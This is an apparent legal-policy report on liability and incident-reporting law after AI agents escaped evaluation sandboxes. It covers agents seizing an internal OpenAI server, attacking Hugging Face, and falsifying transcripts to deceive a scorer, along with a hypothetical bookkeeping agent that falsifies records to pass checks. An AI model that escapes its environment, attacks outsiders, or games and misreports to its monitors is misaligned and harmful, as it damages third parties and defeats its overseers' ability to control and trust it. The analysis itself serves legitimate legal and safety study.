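Hugging Face could also point out that the evaluation's creators had said some tasks might be impossible. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Removing every impossible task would have been difficult, because a task that no model has solved may just be hard. It would have been much easier to tell agents that they could stop and report an impossible task, though it is uncertain how many would have done so.

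### Hindsight and missing safeguards

The timeline makes the warnings look clearer than they probably were. The June 27 alert was for scanning inside the network, which is normal for an agent asked to hack a computer. OpenAI also points out that developers often want agents to find shortcuts, so it is hard to separate acceptable shortcuts from unacceptable ones in training. A court would want to know how many similar alerts the responders handled in a normal month and how many turned out to matter. If hundreds were harmless, the decision to continue would be easier to defend. The July 5 discovery is harder to explain this way, because an agent with administrator rights over the company's own server had plainly gone beyond its task.

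Both companies also stress that the models lacked the safeguards customers get. Developers remove these to measure the most a model can do. In OpenAI's later experiments, its production instructions and tools cut the models' tendency to attack outside their task more than a hundredfold. Anthropic found that one of its product safeguards would have blocked the first three incidents it disclosed.

This is a good answer to a customer who says the incidents prove the product is dangerous, but a weak one to Hugging Face, which was not a party to the test and got no benefit from safeguards that were switched off. A developer that removes protections knows the model may behave worse, so it has more reason to make sure the model cannot get out of the test environment. Anthropic acknowledged that it had been relying largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of that environment.

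The test setting also limits how other plaintiffs can use these events. The bookkeeping agent's customers could use them to show that a capable model may falsify its records to pass a check, but not that the developer knew its agent falsified accounts. An expert developer should have known of that possibility once Wijk and colleagues published in August.

The companies now know much more. In a simulation based on one of its incidents, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30% of the time. Anthropic is unsure how well these figures predict behaviour on the real internet. But if one of the newer models now broke into an outside system during a test, Anthropic could no longer say it had been unaware of the tendency.

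## What do AI safety laws take a developer to know?

OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face publicly on July 21 and also told the European Union's AI regulators, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* by the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), a research organisation. California officials later said that their state's law had not required a report. Reporting laws must set out when a developer knows enough that it has to tell the government, which is a narrower question than a negligence suit raises. California, New York and the European Union word this requirement differently, and some of the wordings are more favourable than others to a developer that finds things out slowly.

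### What a developer must look for in California

SB 53 applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, but its penalties apply only to those that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it assesses catastrophic risks, uses outside evaluators, and identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. The framework must also cover the risk that a model used inside the company gets around the company's oversight. AGORA's copy of the statute does not list any required tests.

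A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of a few listed things, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control. Because "foreseeable" is an objective term, a risk can count even if the developer failed to imagine it. But the developer writes its own testing plan. If it promises one shallow test and runs it, it has probably complied with that part of the law. The developer must also send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. LawAI notes that a company can limit what the state learns by assessing that risk less thoroughly.

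SB 53 does more to pass what someone in the company already knows on to its leaders. A large developer must give its safety staff an anonymous way to report serious dangers, and must share those reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. After that, the leaders could hardly claim they hadn't been told. But a quarterly report could have come too late for OpenAI, because the attack on Hugging Face came less than seven weeks after the first sightings of the message board in May.

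### When a model deceives its developer

The law has four categories of critical safety incident. Three require harm that has already happened, such as a death or injury after a developer loses control of a model. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's "controls or monitoring". The deception must happen outside a test "designed to elicit this behavior" and must show "materially increased catastrophic risk".

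The bookkeeping agent would not qualify because the danger is too small. It deceives customers and might also hide its falsifications from the developer's monitors. But at $1 million a month, the losses it causes would take more than 80 years to reach $1 billion, and they come from thousands of separate sessions.

The exclusion for tests is sensible, because without it a red team that set out to provoke dangerous deception would have to file a report every time it succeeded. But it means a developer can have strong evidence that a model tends to deceive and still have no incident to report. Some of that evidence should still reach the public, because a large developer must summarise its catastrophic-risk assessments when it releases a model.

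KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the law as excluding the kind of evaluation that OpenAI was running in July. That reading seems too broad, because the exclusion appears only in the deception category and covers tests that a developer designed to elicit deception of the developer. OpenAI designed its tests to measure hacking, not to provoke agents into falsifying their own transcripts to fool a scorer, as some did. The scorer was arguably part of OpenAI's monitoring, at least as the agents understood it. OpenAI says the attempts did not affect its real logs, but that may not matter, since the statute covers techniques used "to subvert" monitoring and does not clearly require success.

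The requirement that the deception demonstrate increased catastrophic risk is a bigger obstacle. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. His conclusion is defensible, because the falsified entries were small experiments and nothing published suggests damage anywhere near $1 billion. But the deception category requires only a demonstration of increased risk. The statute lists an unsupervised cyberattack as one of the routes to catastrophe, and about 700 agents had attacked another company without anyone at OpenAI noticing. A lawyer could therefore reasonably have advised OpenAI to report the attack.

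LawAI objects that no developer can judge with confidence whether an incident shows "materially increased" risk. Suppose a safety team concludes from an incident that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 2 in 10,000, not 1 in 10,000. The risk has doubled but is still tiny, and SB 53 sets no numerical threshold for a material change. An incident can also fall outside the law because the model involved used too little computing power to count as a frontier model. Public data do not show whether the internal OpenAI model mainly responsible for the break-in had used enough, though another model also took part.

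It is hard for anyone outside the companies to tell how well the companies are applying these definitions. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

### When the clock starts

| Rule | In force | What starts the clock | Time to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | "Discovering" the incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if the developer discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
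| New York's RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | A determination that an incident occurred, or facts that support a reasonable belief (accounts differ) | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | August 2, 2025, for general-purpose models | Not specified | "Without undue delay" |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | For developers that sign it | Becoming aware of the model's involvement in a serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |

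New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. She signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Like SB 53, the act requires large developers to publish safety protocols. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says the final version kept the 72-hour deadline but dropped third-party audits and whistleblower protections.

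Accounts of the act differ on what starts the 72 hours. In the passage that IRMI reproduces, the period starts once the facts support a reasonable belief. Hochul's memo on the agreed changes, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), refers to 72 hours from "having made or reached the determination". The enacted amendment will control, and which phrase it uses could shift the deadline by weeks.

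OpenAI's July timeline shows why it matters what starts the reporting clock. On July 5, its staff found that agents had taken over an internal server. Suppose a law had required a report whenever a model got around its developer's controls in a seriously dangerous way. If the clock started when the company had facts supporting a reasonable belief that this had happened, OpenAI would arguably have had to report by July 8, three days before the attack on Hugging Face began. If it started with a determination, no report would have been due until someone with authority classified the event, and a company could delay that by leaving it to a committee that meets once a month.

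"Discovering" an incident could mean just finding the takeover, or also recognising that it was serious enough to count as an incident. Under the first reading, OpenAI's report would have been due on July 20. Under the second, the 15 days might not have started until July 20, when staff linked the agents to Hugging Face, in which case the report would have been due on August 4. Unlike the pension law in Sulyma's case, SB 53 has no alternative deadline based on what a party should have known, so it would be hard to argue that a developer "discovers" whatever it ought to have found.

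A reporting deadline that runs from discovery rewards slow discovery, and it never starts for a developer that doesn't find the incident. Anthropic took more than six months to find its fourth incident, from January 2026. If that incident had been reportable, the company would have had 15 days from the date it found out, and the earlier months would not have counted toward the deadline.

A reasonable-belief rule removes the delay between seeing the evidence and admitting what it means, but a developer still has to learn the facts first. If the bookkeeping developer leaves 200,000 flags unread, it has not learned what they would show, and the time limit does not start to run. Staff who respond to an incident have learned the facts, and their knowledge counts as the company's.

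Other parts of SB 53 reduce the reward for not looking. A large developer's framework has to describe how it identifies critical safety incidents, so ignoring its own detection process would be a separate violation. Members of the public can also report incidents to the state, so a victim such as Hugging Face might report one before the developer does. But the developer still decides how much detection to promise. LawAI would close that gap by requiring developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, expressly to discourage willful blindness. This duty would also apply to developers who think deception is possible but unlikely, and who therefore fall outside the courts' willful-blindness test.

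### Gaps in the European rule

The EU's AI Act already comes close to requiring some developers to look for serious incidents. Under Article 55, developers of the most capable general-purpose models, those "with systemic risk", must "keep track of, document, and report" these incidents. A company that did not track them could not excuse itself by saying that it had found none. The Code of Practice goes further and commits its signatories to search for incidents, for example in media reports and research papers.

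Read literally, the EU's definition of a serious incident would leave out the attack on Hugging Face. LawAI explains that the EU wrote the definition for AI systems with a particular use and didn't adapt it when it later added the rules on general-purpose models. The definition covers deaths and serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Only harm to property plausibly fits the attack, and "property" here seems to mean physical objects.

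The European Commission, which alone enforces these rules, has tried to fix this through guidelines that add "serious cybersecurity breaches". The Code of Practice has similar wording. The guidelines give cyberattacks and a model's "(self-)exfiltration", the copying of its own parameters out of a secure environment, as examples. LawAI argues that the word "self" shows the model can be the attacker as well as the target. This reading is reasonable and fits the purpose of the law, but neither the guidelines nor the code binds a court. OpenAI has signed the code, and the Commission says it will concentrate on whether signatories keep to it.

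Unreleased models are another gap, because the act covers models on the EU market. OpenAI says that the internal model behind most of the July attack was "not intended for public release". OpenAI released the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to the public on July 9, two days before the attack on Hugging Face began. LawAI thinks that Sol's involvement is the more natural trigger for a report, which would then have to cover the internal model as well. If only the internal model had taken part, the duty to report would have been much less certain.

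OpenAI did report the July attack, but it did not tell the EU's AI Office about an incident in May, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. It has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI attributes this reporting record at least partly to uncertainty about what the law covers. That is plausible, but the record would also fit a company that reports only the incidents that will become widely known anyway.

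Deception that doesn't involve breaching a computer system is even harder to fit into these rules. The bookkeeping agent breaches no system, and its customers lose money, not physical property. LawAI would extend reporting to loss of control, harmful manipulation, and near misses that show a material increase in risk. Reporting near misses would again require the judgment about materiality that LawAI criticises in SB 53.

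### How California responded

Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the attack in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI on September 29, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued the company on November 16. The caption of the department's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53, so the state's ability to act did not depend on a reporting threshold.

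The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped. OpenAI may have been reckless if it saw the signs and ignored them, but may only have been careless if it missed them. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports a further allegation, that OpenAI told the attorney general it had lost control of agents "over 80 times" during testing. Eighty escapes before July would be powerful evidence of notice, but if OpenAI found most of them in a search afterwards, they would be better evidence of how it monitored its agents than of what it knew.

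OpenAI asked for a stricter law in August, although it had lobbied against SB 53 the year before. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that the company wants developers to be required to monitor new models during training and evaluation for serious incidents such as break-ins. One software executive warned that the expense could protect OpenAI from smaller rivals. A monitoring duty would directly address slow discovery, though it would also cost a company with OpenAI's revenue relatively little.

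In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes, including a definition of critical safety incidents that covers recent losses of control (Governor of California, *Executive Order N-9-26*, 2026). The resulting proposals would expand incident reporting, require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and have the state, not the companies, set baseline safety standards (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). As of December 1, these were still proposals. Wolffe reports in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (2026) that four lawmakers had drafted bills and that the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, wants "full incident reporting".

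LawAI suggests that the new definition list events anyone can observe, such as an autonomous cyberattack or a model's circumvention of its developer's controls, and make them reportable whether or not they do harm. That would prevent most disputes about when a developer "knew" it had an incident. It could also produce a flood of reports. If 1 in 100,000 outputs showed a model working around a safety check, a company would have ten incidents for every million outputs, most of them trivial. A sensible rule would require individual reports of attacks on outsiders and a periodic count of the small cases. The count might be more useful to a regulator, because a rising rate is a warning even if no single event is serious.

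### Using a breach to prove negligence

Only the attorney general can sue for SB 53's penalties, but a person harmed by a model may be able to use a violation to prove negligence. Under section 669 of California's Evidence Code, a court presumes that a defendant was negligent if it violated a statute, the violation caused the injury, the injury was of the kind the statute was meant to prevent, and the victim belonged to the group the statute was meant to protect. The defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that it did what a careful person trying to obey the law would have done.

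A late report would rarely meet these conditions. If OpenAI had owed California a report by July 20, missing that deadline could not have caused an attack that had ended a week earlier. Even a report due on July 8 would have helped Hugging Face only if officials had read it and intervened within three days.

A plaintiff has a better chance if the developer broke its own published framework. Suppose a large developer promises in its framework that staff will confirm that every test environment is offline before a cybersecurity evaluation. Staff skip the check, and a model breaks into a hospital's records. SB 53 requires the developer to comply with its framework, so skipping the check violates the statute, and the missing check plainly contributed to the break-in. The developer's best reply would be that the legislature was concerned with catastrophes and that a break-in costing $3 million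 is not that kind of harm, and a court could well agree.

Even without the presumption, the hospital could use the framework to show the jury that the developer had recognised the danger and thought the check practical, two of the things a plaintiff otherwise needs an expert to establish. This would not settle the case, since a company may promise more than reasonable care requires. Weekly review is not negligent just because the framework promised daily review of every transcript. A customer who relied on that promise might have a better claim for misrepresentation.

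Complying with a safety law helps a developer less than breaching it hurts. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that following regulations usually does not guarantee a defence, and SB 53 has a clause to that effect, which makes its duties "cumulative" with those under other laws and does not limit existing rights or remedies. The legislature also wrote that safety would depend partly on developers taking "due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. This statement of intent creates no duty, but it makes it hard to argue that the state expected no care beyond publishing a framework.

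A developer can comply with SB 53 without running any test for falsified accounts, because the statute is about catastrophes. Compliance is therefore almost no evidence of whether the developer was careful with the bookkeeping agent. A claim of compliance may also be hard to check. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has "no systematic way to verify compliance" and that enforcement depends on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The independent verifiers that California plans to certify could eventually supply better evidence, including evidence against the developers that hire them.

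### The duty of care that California rejected

An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to avoid unreasonable risks of "critical harm", which included mass casualties, damage of at least $500 million and other grave harms. It would also have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. The legislature passed the bill in 2024, but Newsom vetoed it that September, arguing that a law aimed only at the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", according to KQED.

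SB 1047 also contained the 72-hour deadline based on reasonable belief that later appeared in New York's bill. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, told Mission Local that he believes it would have covered the July attack. He may be right, since the bill did not require anyone to have been hurt. But an incident still had to increase the risk of a critical harm, so OpenAI and the state could have had much the same argument about materiality.

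The veto probably matters less for the duty of care than Wiener's supporters suggest, because ordinary negligence law already requires reasonable care when a model may injure people or damage property. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general enforce that standard for the gravest risks, without a private plaintiff having to establish that the developer owed her a duty. It would not have helped the bookkeeping agent's customers, whose losses are far too small.

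## Who bears the loss if no available test could have found the deception?

Negligence law leaves some losses with the victim. If the bookkeeping developer had run every check worth its cost, it would have taken reasonable care, even if the agent had still falsified a customer's records. The customer would bear her $5,000 loss unless her contract let her recover it. Strict liability would make the developer pay for the loss without a finding of fault. Producers often answer a strict-liability claim with the state-of-the-art defence, which argues that the knowledge available at the time could not have revealed the defect.

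The bookkeeping agent would probably not qualify for that defence anywhere, because a program that compared its records with the bank statements would have exposed it. The defence matters for a version of the agent whose falsifications no check available at release could have found. Courts have faced similar problems with asbestos, drugs and blood.

### Asbestos, antibiotics and unknowable dangers

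New Jersey workers who had handled asbestos from the 1930s onwards sued the manufacturers for failing to warn them. The companies replied that until the 1960s doctors thought the danger was confined to textile mills, where the dust was much thicker. The workers disputed this, but in *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp* (1982) the New Jersey Supreme Court assumed that the companies were right and still rejected the defence.

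The judges followed a method proposed by the legal scholar John Wade. A court assumes that the seller knew of the danger, then asks whether selling the product in that condition would have been negligent. The seller's knowledge is "supplied as a matter of law", which goes further than constructive knowledge because it treats the seller as knowing facts that no investigation could have revealed. The judges denied that they were demanding the impossible, reasoning that the product was unsafe and that whoever sold it should compensate the people it hurt. They also asked why a company should be liable for a danger that only a genius could have discovered, but not for an equally serious one that nobody could have discovered.

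Two years later the same court retreated in a case about Declomycin, one of a family of antibiotics called tetracyclines. Carol Feldman's father, a doctor, gave her the drug several times when she was a small child, and her teeth grew in gray. By 1960 researchers had found that tetracyclines built up in the bones and teeth of animals, and that 40 of 50 children with cystic fibrosis who had taken massive doses had dark stains on their teeth. But there was little evidence about Declomycin itself. In November 1962 its maker, Lederle, proposed a warning for all its tetracyclines, and the FDA approved one for the others but not for Declomycin. Eight doctors complained to Lederle about stained teeth in 1963, and the warning appeared that December.

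The New Jersey Supreme Court's *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984) requires drug makers to warn only of dangers they knew about or should have known about from reasonably obtainable information. But the company must prove that the information was "not reasonably available or obtainable". New Jersey Courts quote this passage in their model jury instructions. The court also limited *Beshada* to its own facts, which left asbestos companies under the older rule, as the US District Court for the District of New Jersey confirmed in *In re Asbestos Litigation* (1986).

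California's highest court took a similar position in *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas* (1991), another asbestos case. It held that a manufacturer is strictly liable for failing to warn of a risk only if the best scientific knowledge of the time made that risk known or knowable. This rule is still stricter than negligence, because a company that knew of a risk can be liable even if it reasonably thought the risk too slight to mention. Ramakrishnan quotes a later California decision in which the court, borrowing from *Anderson*, doubted whether manufacturers could insure against "unknowable risks and hazards".

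*Feldman*'s rule on proof could decide a case about model deception. A developer can easily show that its own tests found nothing, but showing that no other method would have found anything is much harder. The history of Declomycin should also worry a developer whose new model has passed its tests but shares most of its training with an older one that falsified records. Lederle was in a similar position, with good evidence about closely related drugs but little about the one it was selling.

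### Whose knowledge is available?

The European Union's 1985 directive on defective products made producers strictly liable but let each country allow the state-of-the-art defence. In Britain's version, the defence depended on whether a producer of similar goods "might be expected to have discovered" the defect. The European Commission thought this wording excused producers who had merely been careful, and took Britain to the European Court of Justice.

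In *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997), the judges ruled that the defence depends on the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge, not on industry practice or what the producer itself knew. But that knowledge must have been accessible when the product went into circulation. The court's adviser, Advocate General Tesauro, gave the example of research published in Chinese in a local Manchurian journal that nobody outside the region reads. A European producer might not have to know about that research. Britain won the case because the Commission had not shown that British judges would misapply the wording.

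An English-language paper on lie detection that anyone can download is clearly accessible, so a developer could not rely on the defence just because no competitor had adopted the method. This is harsher than the negligence standard Choi describes, which does not require a developer to use cutting-edge techniques. Research that a rival laboratory keeps to itself is not accessible in this way. A few companies do much of the work on the internal workings of large models, so whether a deception counts as discoverable could depend on what those companies choose to publish.

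### The virus in the blood supply

The English case *A v National Blood Authority* (2001) concerned a danger that everyone in the field knew about but could not detect. The 114 claimants had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions given from March 1988 onwards. Doctors had known since the 1970s that transfusions could pass on a form of hepatitis that was neither type A nor type B, but before there was a test, nobody could tell which bags carried the virus. Researchers identified it in the late 1980s, and British blood services began routine screening in September 1991.

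The authority argued that patients could expect only reasonable precautions, so an infected bag was not defective if nobody could have avoided the infection. Mr Justice Burton disagreed. He held that the public had not been told of the risk and was entitled to expect clean blood, however hard the infection was to avoid. He called the infected bags "non-standard" products because they differed from what the producer meant to supply.

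The authority then relied on the state-of-the-art defence, since no test could have found the virus in a particular bag. Burton rejected this too. In his view, the defence covers only dangers nobody knows about. Once a producer knows that its product sometimes carries a defect, it supplies the product at its own risk, even if it cannot identify the defective units. Germany's highest civil court had taken the same view in a 1995 case about a mineral water bottle that exploded because of a crack too fine to detect.

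Other courts have been more lenient with suppliers of blood. In 1999 an Amsterdam court held that transfused blood containing HIV, from a donor infected too recently for tests to show it, was defective, but it allowed the defence. *Feldman* describes a 1975 New Jersey case, *Brody v. Overlook Hospital*, in which neither the hospital nor the county blood bank could have detected hepatitis in the blood. The court refused to impose strict liability, mainly to protect non-profit suppliers of something vital to public health. The *Feldman* court would not extend that protection to drug companies, which sell for profit, as most leading AI developers do.

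Two later English cases about artificial hips, from 2016 and 2018, also make Burton's ruling less secure. The judges held that a court may consider how avoidable a risk was when deciding whether a product is defective, but neither decision overruled his answer on the defence.

### Is a model like a bag of blood?

The comparison works well if a bag of blood corresponds to a single session. Suppose the bookkeeping developer has learned that its agent falsifies 1 session in 100,000 but cannot tell which. It is then in the blood authority's position, and on Burton's reasoning it would have no defence for any session it sold after that.

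The comparison works less well if the bag of blood corresponds to a model. Before release, the developer knew that some models deceive but could not tell whether its own was one of them. Donated blood, however, is a single kind of product, and doctors had followed enough patients to know that it regularly infected some of them. Models differ in their training and uses, and nobody has a comparable figure for how many of them deceive. Much also depends, as in negligence, on how broadly a court describes the danger. If knowing that "AI models can deceive" were enough to defeat the defence, knowing that "drugs can have side effects" would defeat it for every drug, and the defence would protect almost nobody.

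The danger therefore has to be fairly specific. Falsifying a record to satisfy a check seems specific enough, at least since Wijk and colleagues' report in August 2026. Under Burton's approach, a developer that released the bookkeeping agent after that report should probably lose, even if it could not detect the falsifications. The developer would have a better argument if its model had deceived people in a way that no researcher had described or predicted.

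The developer is in a worse position than the hospitals were, because a company can usually put off the release of a bookkeeping agent. If hospitals had stopped giving transfusions while they waited for a test, patients would have died.

### Europe's new rules for software

The new EU Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 rules. The new directive treats software as a product, including AI systems that customers use over the internet, but excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

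Under the 1985 directive, the state-of-the-art defence depended on what was known when the product went into circulation. The new directive keeps the defence but also counts knowledge that became available while the product was still within the manufacturer's control, and a manufacturer that can supply software updates may still have that control. Suppose a developer releases a hosted agent in January 2027 and a researcher publishes a method in June that would expose its deception. If the agent injures someone in September, the developer can't rely on what was known in January. It can also be liable for failing to supply an update needed to keep the agent safe.

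A claimant who presents a plausible claim can also ask the court to order disclosure of relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. The court presumes that the product was defective if the developer doesn't comply, if the product broke mandatory safety rules designed to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. If the technology is so complex that proof is excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The developer can rebut these presumptions, but it must also prove the state-of-the-art defence to rely on it.

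None of this would help the bookkeeping customers. The directive compensates individuals for death, injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used only for professional purposes and data used professionally, so a business that loses money because of false accounts has no claim under it. The Commission had proposed a companion directive to make fault-based claims about AI easier to prove, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

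A patient would be in a much stronger position if she were injured by an agent that managed hospital prescriptions and concealed a dosing error. She could ask for the logs and argue that a concealed overdose is an obvious malfunction. The developer would then have to show that the most advanced accessible knowledge could not have revealed the problem, up to the time the agent left the developer's control.

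Even then, the result could depend on where she lives. Member states had to pass their own laws by December 9, 2026. The directive lets them exclude the defence, though new exclusions must cover specific types of product and serve a public interest. Under the 1985 directive, Finland and Luxembourg excluded the defence altogether, Spain excluded it for food and medicines, and France excluded it for products taken from the human body. If a government misses the deadline, a patient generally can't enforce the new directive directly against a private company, but judges must interpret existing national law to match the directive as far as they can. Great Britain, which has left the EU, still has its 1987 act.

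### Weil's case for strict liability

American law has no single answer. Courts have not settled whether an AI model is a product, although a federal judge in Florida held in 2025 that a chatbot was one. As Ramakrishnan points out, product liability applies only to products that a company sells or distributes, so it would not have covered the models that attacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's internal tests.

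Scholars also disagree about what kind of defect a deceptive model has. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, would treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, for which American producers are normally liable even if they were careful. Ramakrishnan doubts the label fits, because a manufacturing defect is a flaw in one item, like the crack in the German bottle, while a model's flaw is usually present in every copy.

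In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil looks outside product law and compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. Courts class such activities as abnormally dangerous and make the people who engage in them pay for the resulting harm, even if they took every reasonable precaution. He argues that negligence is too narrow for advanced AI. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether she needed such a heavy car or whether her trip was worth the risk to other people. Weil expects courts to ask, similarly, whether AI developers used the established safety techniques, but not whether they should have released the model at all.

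If negligence governs, a developer that used every established technique would owe nothing for a deception those techniques could not prevent. In a July 2026 paper that Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil writes that "negligence doctrine has no purchase" in such cases, because no court could name a precaution the developer should have taken. Strict liability would make the developer consider the expected harm from deception when deciding whether to release the model. It would discourage a release only if that harm came close to the benefits, and Weil thinks developers should hesitate in that case.

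To meet the usual American test, an activity must be uncommon and must pose a highly significant risk even when everyone takes reasonable care. Weil thinks training frontier models is clearly uncommon because it takes so much computing power, but expects a dispute over the risk. Ramakrishnan replies that dangerous capabilities will soon spread to many more developers, which would make it harder to call the activity uncommon.

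In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) also defends a narrower rule from a Rhode Island bill he helped design. He imagines a user who tells an agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent steals people's identities and hides the theft, so even a careful user would neither prevent nor notice it. The bill would make the developer liable if the agent's conduct would be a tort if a human did it, and if neither the user nor anyone who had modified the model intended it or could have foreseen it. The court would presume that the agent had the mental state the court would infer from the same behaviour in a person.

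Kevin Frazier objects in AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) that the bill could make developers pay even if they had taken considerable care. That is the bill's purpose, so he is objecting to strict liability itself. He worries, more persuasively, that judges lack the technical knowledge to shape a field whose norms are still forming. But strict liability would spare them the hardest technical question, which is whether the developer's testing was good enough.

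### Can releasing a model be negligent?

Ramakrishnan thinks Weil has misread negligence law, because releasing a model despite a large risk that nobody can explain or reduce can itself be careless. He cites a 1951 English case about a woman hit by a cricket ball, in which Lord Reid said that people should not play cricket on a ground where the game creates a substantial risk. He also relies on *Lance*, the diet-drug case. Courts rarely question whether a car trip was necessary, because society accepts the ordinary risks of driving, but it has not accepted the release of AI systems that might steal or encourage suicide.

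He seems right that a court could find a release negligent, but his answer covers only unreasonable releases. If the developer of the bookkeeping agent reasonably put the chance of the flaw at 10%, the expected loss to customers was $1.2 million a year, or half a cent per session. The agent would be worth using even at ten times that cost, so a jury should find the release reasonable. If no available check could have exposed the flaw, the customers would bear the whole $12 million. In cases like this, Ramakrishnan's reply does not answer Weil's complaint that negligence leaves innocent victims unpaid.

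Ramakrishnan has another reason to resist strict liability. General-purpose models produce large benefits for people who never pay the developer, and a company that must pay for every harm but cannot collect for every benefit will be too cautious. For example, a medical chatbot that suggests a plausible but wrong diagnosis may contribute to a patient's death. If the developer had to pay whenever this happened, it might train the chatbot to say very little, even if franker answers would save more lives. Weil would address this by subsidizing beneficial AI. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change the developer's reasons for suppressing a particular risky answer.

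That objection is strong for medical advice but weak for falsified accounts. Nobody benefits from a false reconciliation, so making the developer pay for each one would not discourage any useful answer. That liability could still make the developer more cautious about offering bookkeeping at all.

### The malfunction inference

Ramakrishnan would also make negligence easier to prove. Under his malfunction inference, a plaintiff who shows that a model behaved in a clearly wrongful way could take her case to a jury without any other evidence of carelessness. Courts already allow something similar when an accident is of a kind that usually results from negligence. He suggests defining a malfunction either as behaviour that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a human did it, or as behaviour that violates a clear expectation of safety. The jury could still decide for the developer. In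 a stronger version, the developer would lose unless it proved that it had been careful.

If the bookkeeping agent invents a bank transfer to explain a changed figure, it has plainly malfunctioned under the first definition. If it only misreads a figure, the customer would probably need more evidence, because a careful human bookkeeper might make the same mistake. The inference would also help plaintiffs who can't find an expert witness because many independent specialists used to work for the leading laboratories or depend on them for access to models.

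The inference that a developer was careless is weaker where careful developers can't prevent the deception. Suppose half of all developers are careless, and 90% of careless developers produce an agent that falsifies records. If 30% of careful developers do too, a falsified record means a 75% chance that the agent's developer was careless. If 80% do, the chance falls to about 53%. If care makes no difference, a falsified record is no evidence of carelessness. So the inference is least justified for deception that no available test can find, although a jury might well rule against the developer anyway. Ramakrishnan accepts that his proposal would bring negligence closer to strict liability in practice.

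### When the developer cannot pay

Liability of any kind has little effect on a developer that could never pay for the harm. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a company worth $5 billion choosing among three safety programmes for a model that might cause $200 billion of damage. Because the company can't lose more than $5 billion, it values the programmes very differently from everyone else.

| Safety programme | Chance of catastrophe | Company's expected cost under strict liability | Under negligence, if the advanced programme is careful enough | Under negligence, if only the comprehensive one is |
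|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $60 million | $60 million |
| Advanced, $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $50 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive, $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $200 million | $200 million |

Under strict liability, a company that cares only about money chooses the basic programme. Under negligence it chooses the advanced one, if that is enough to escape liability. Ramakrishnan concludes that negligence gives better incentives when bankruptcy is possible, and here it does. But he also thinks it gives a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive programme, and on his figures that incentive is far too small. If the full $200 billion is counted, the expected cost to society is $400 million under the comprehensive programme, about $1 billion under the advanced one and $2 billion under the basic one. A court applying Hand's formula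 would therefore require the comprehensive programme, but the company would then go back to the basic one and risk bankruptcy.

Weil would make developers pay punitive damages for near misses. If a model did a small amount of harm that its developer could afford to compensate, but in a way that could easily have been a catastrophe, the damages would be based on the larger risk. He would also require developers to carry more insurance as their models' dangerous capabilities increase, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*. Weil calculates that punitive damages could account for harms 1,000 times larger than anyone could insure if there were 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, but only ten times larger if there were ten.

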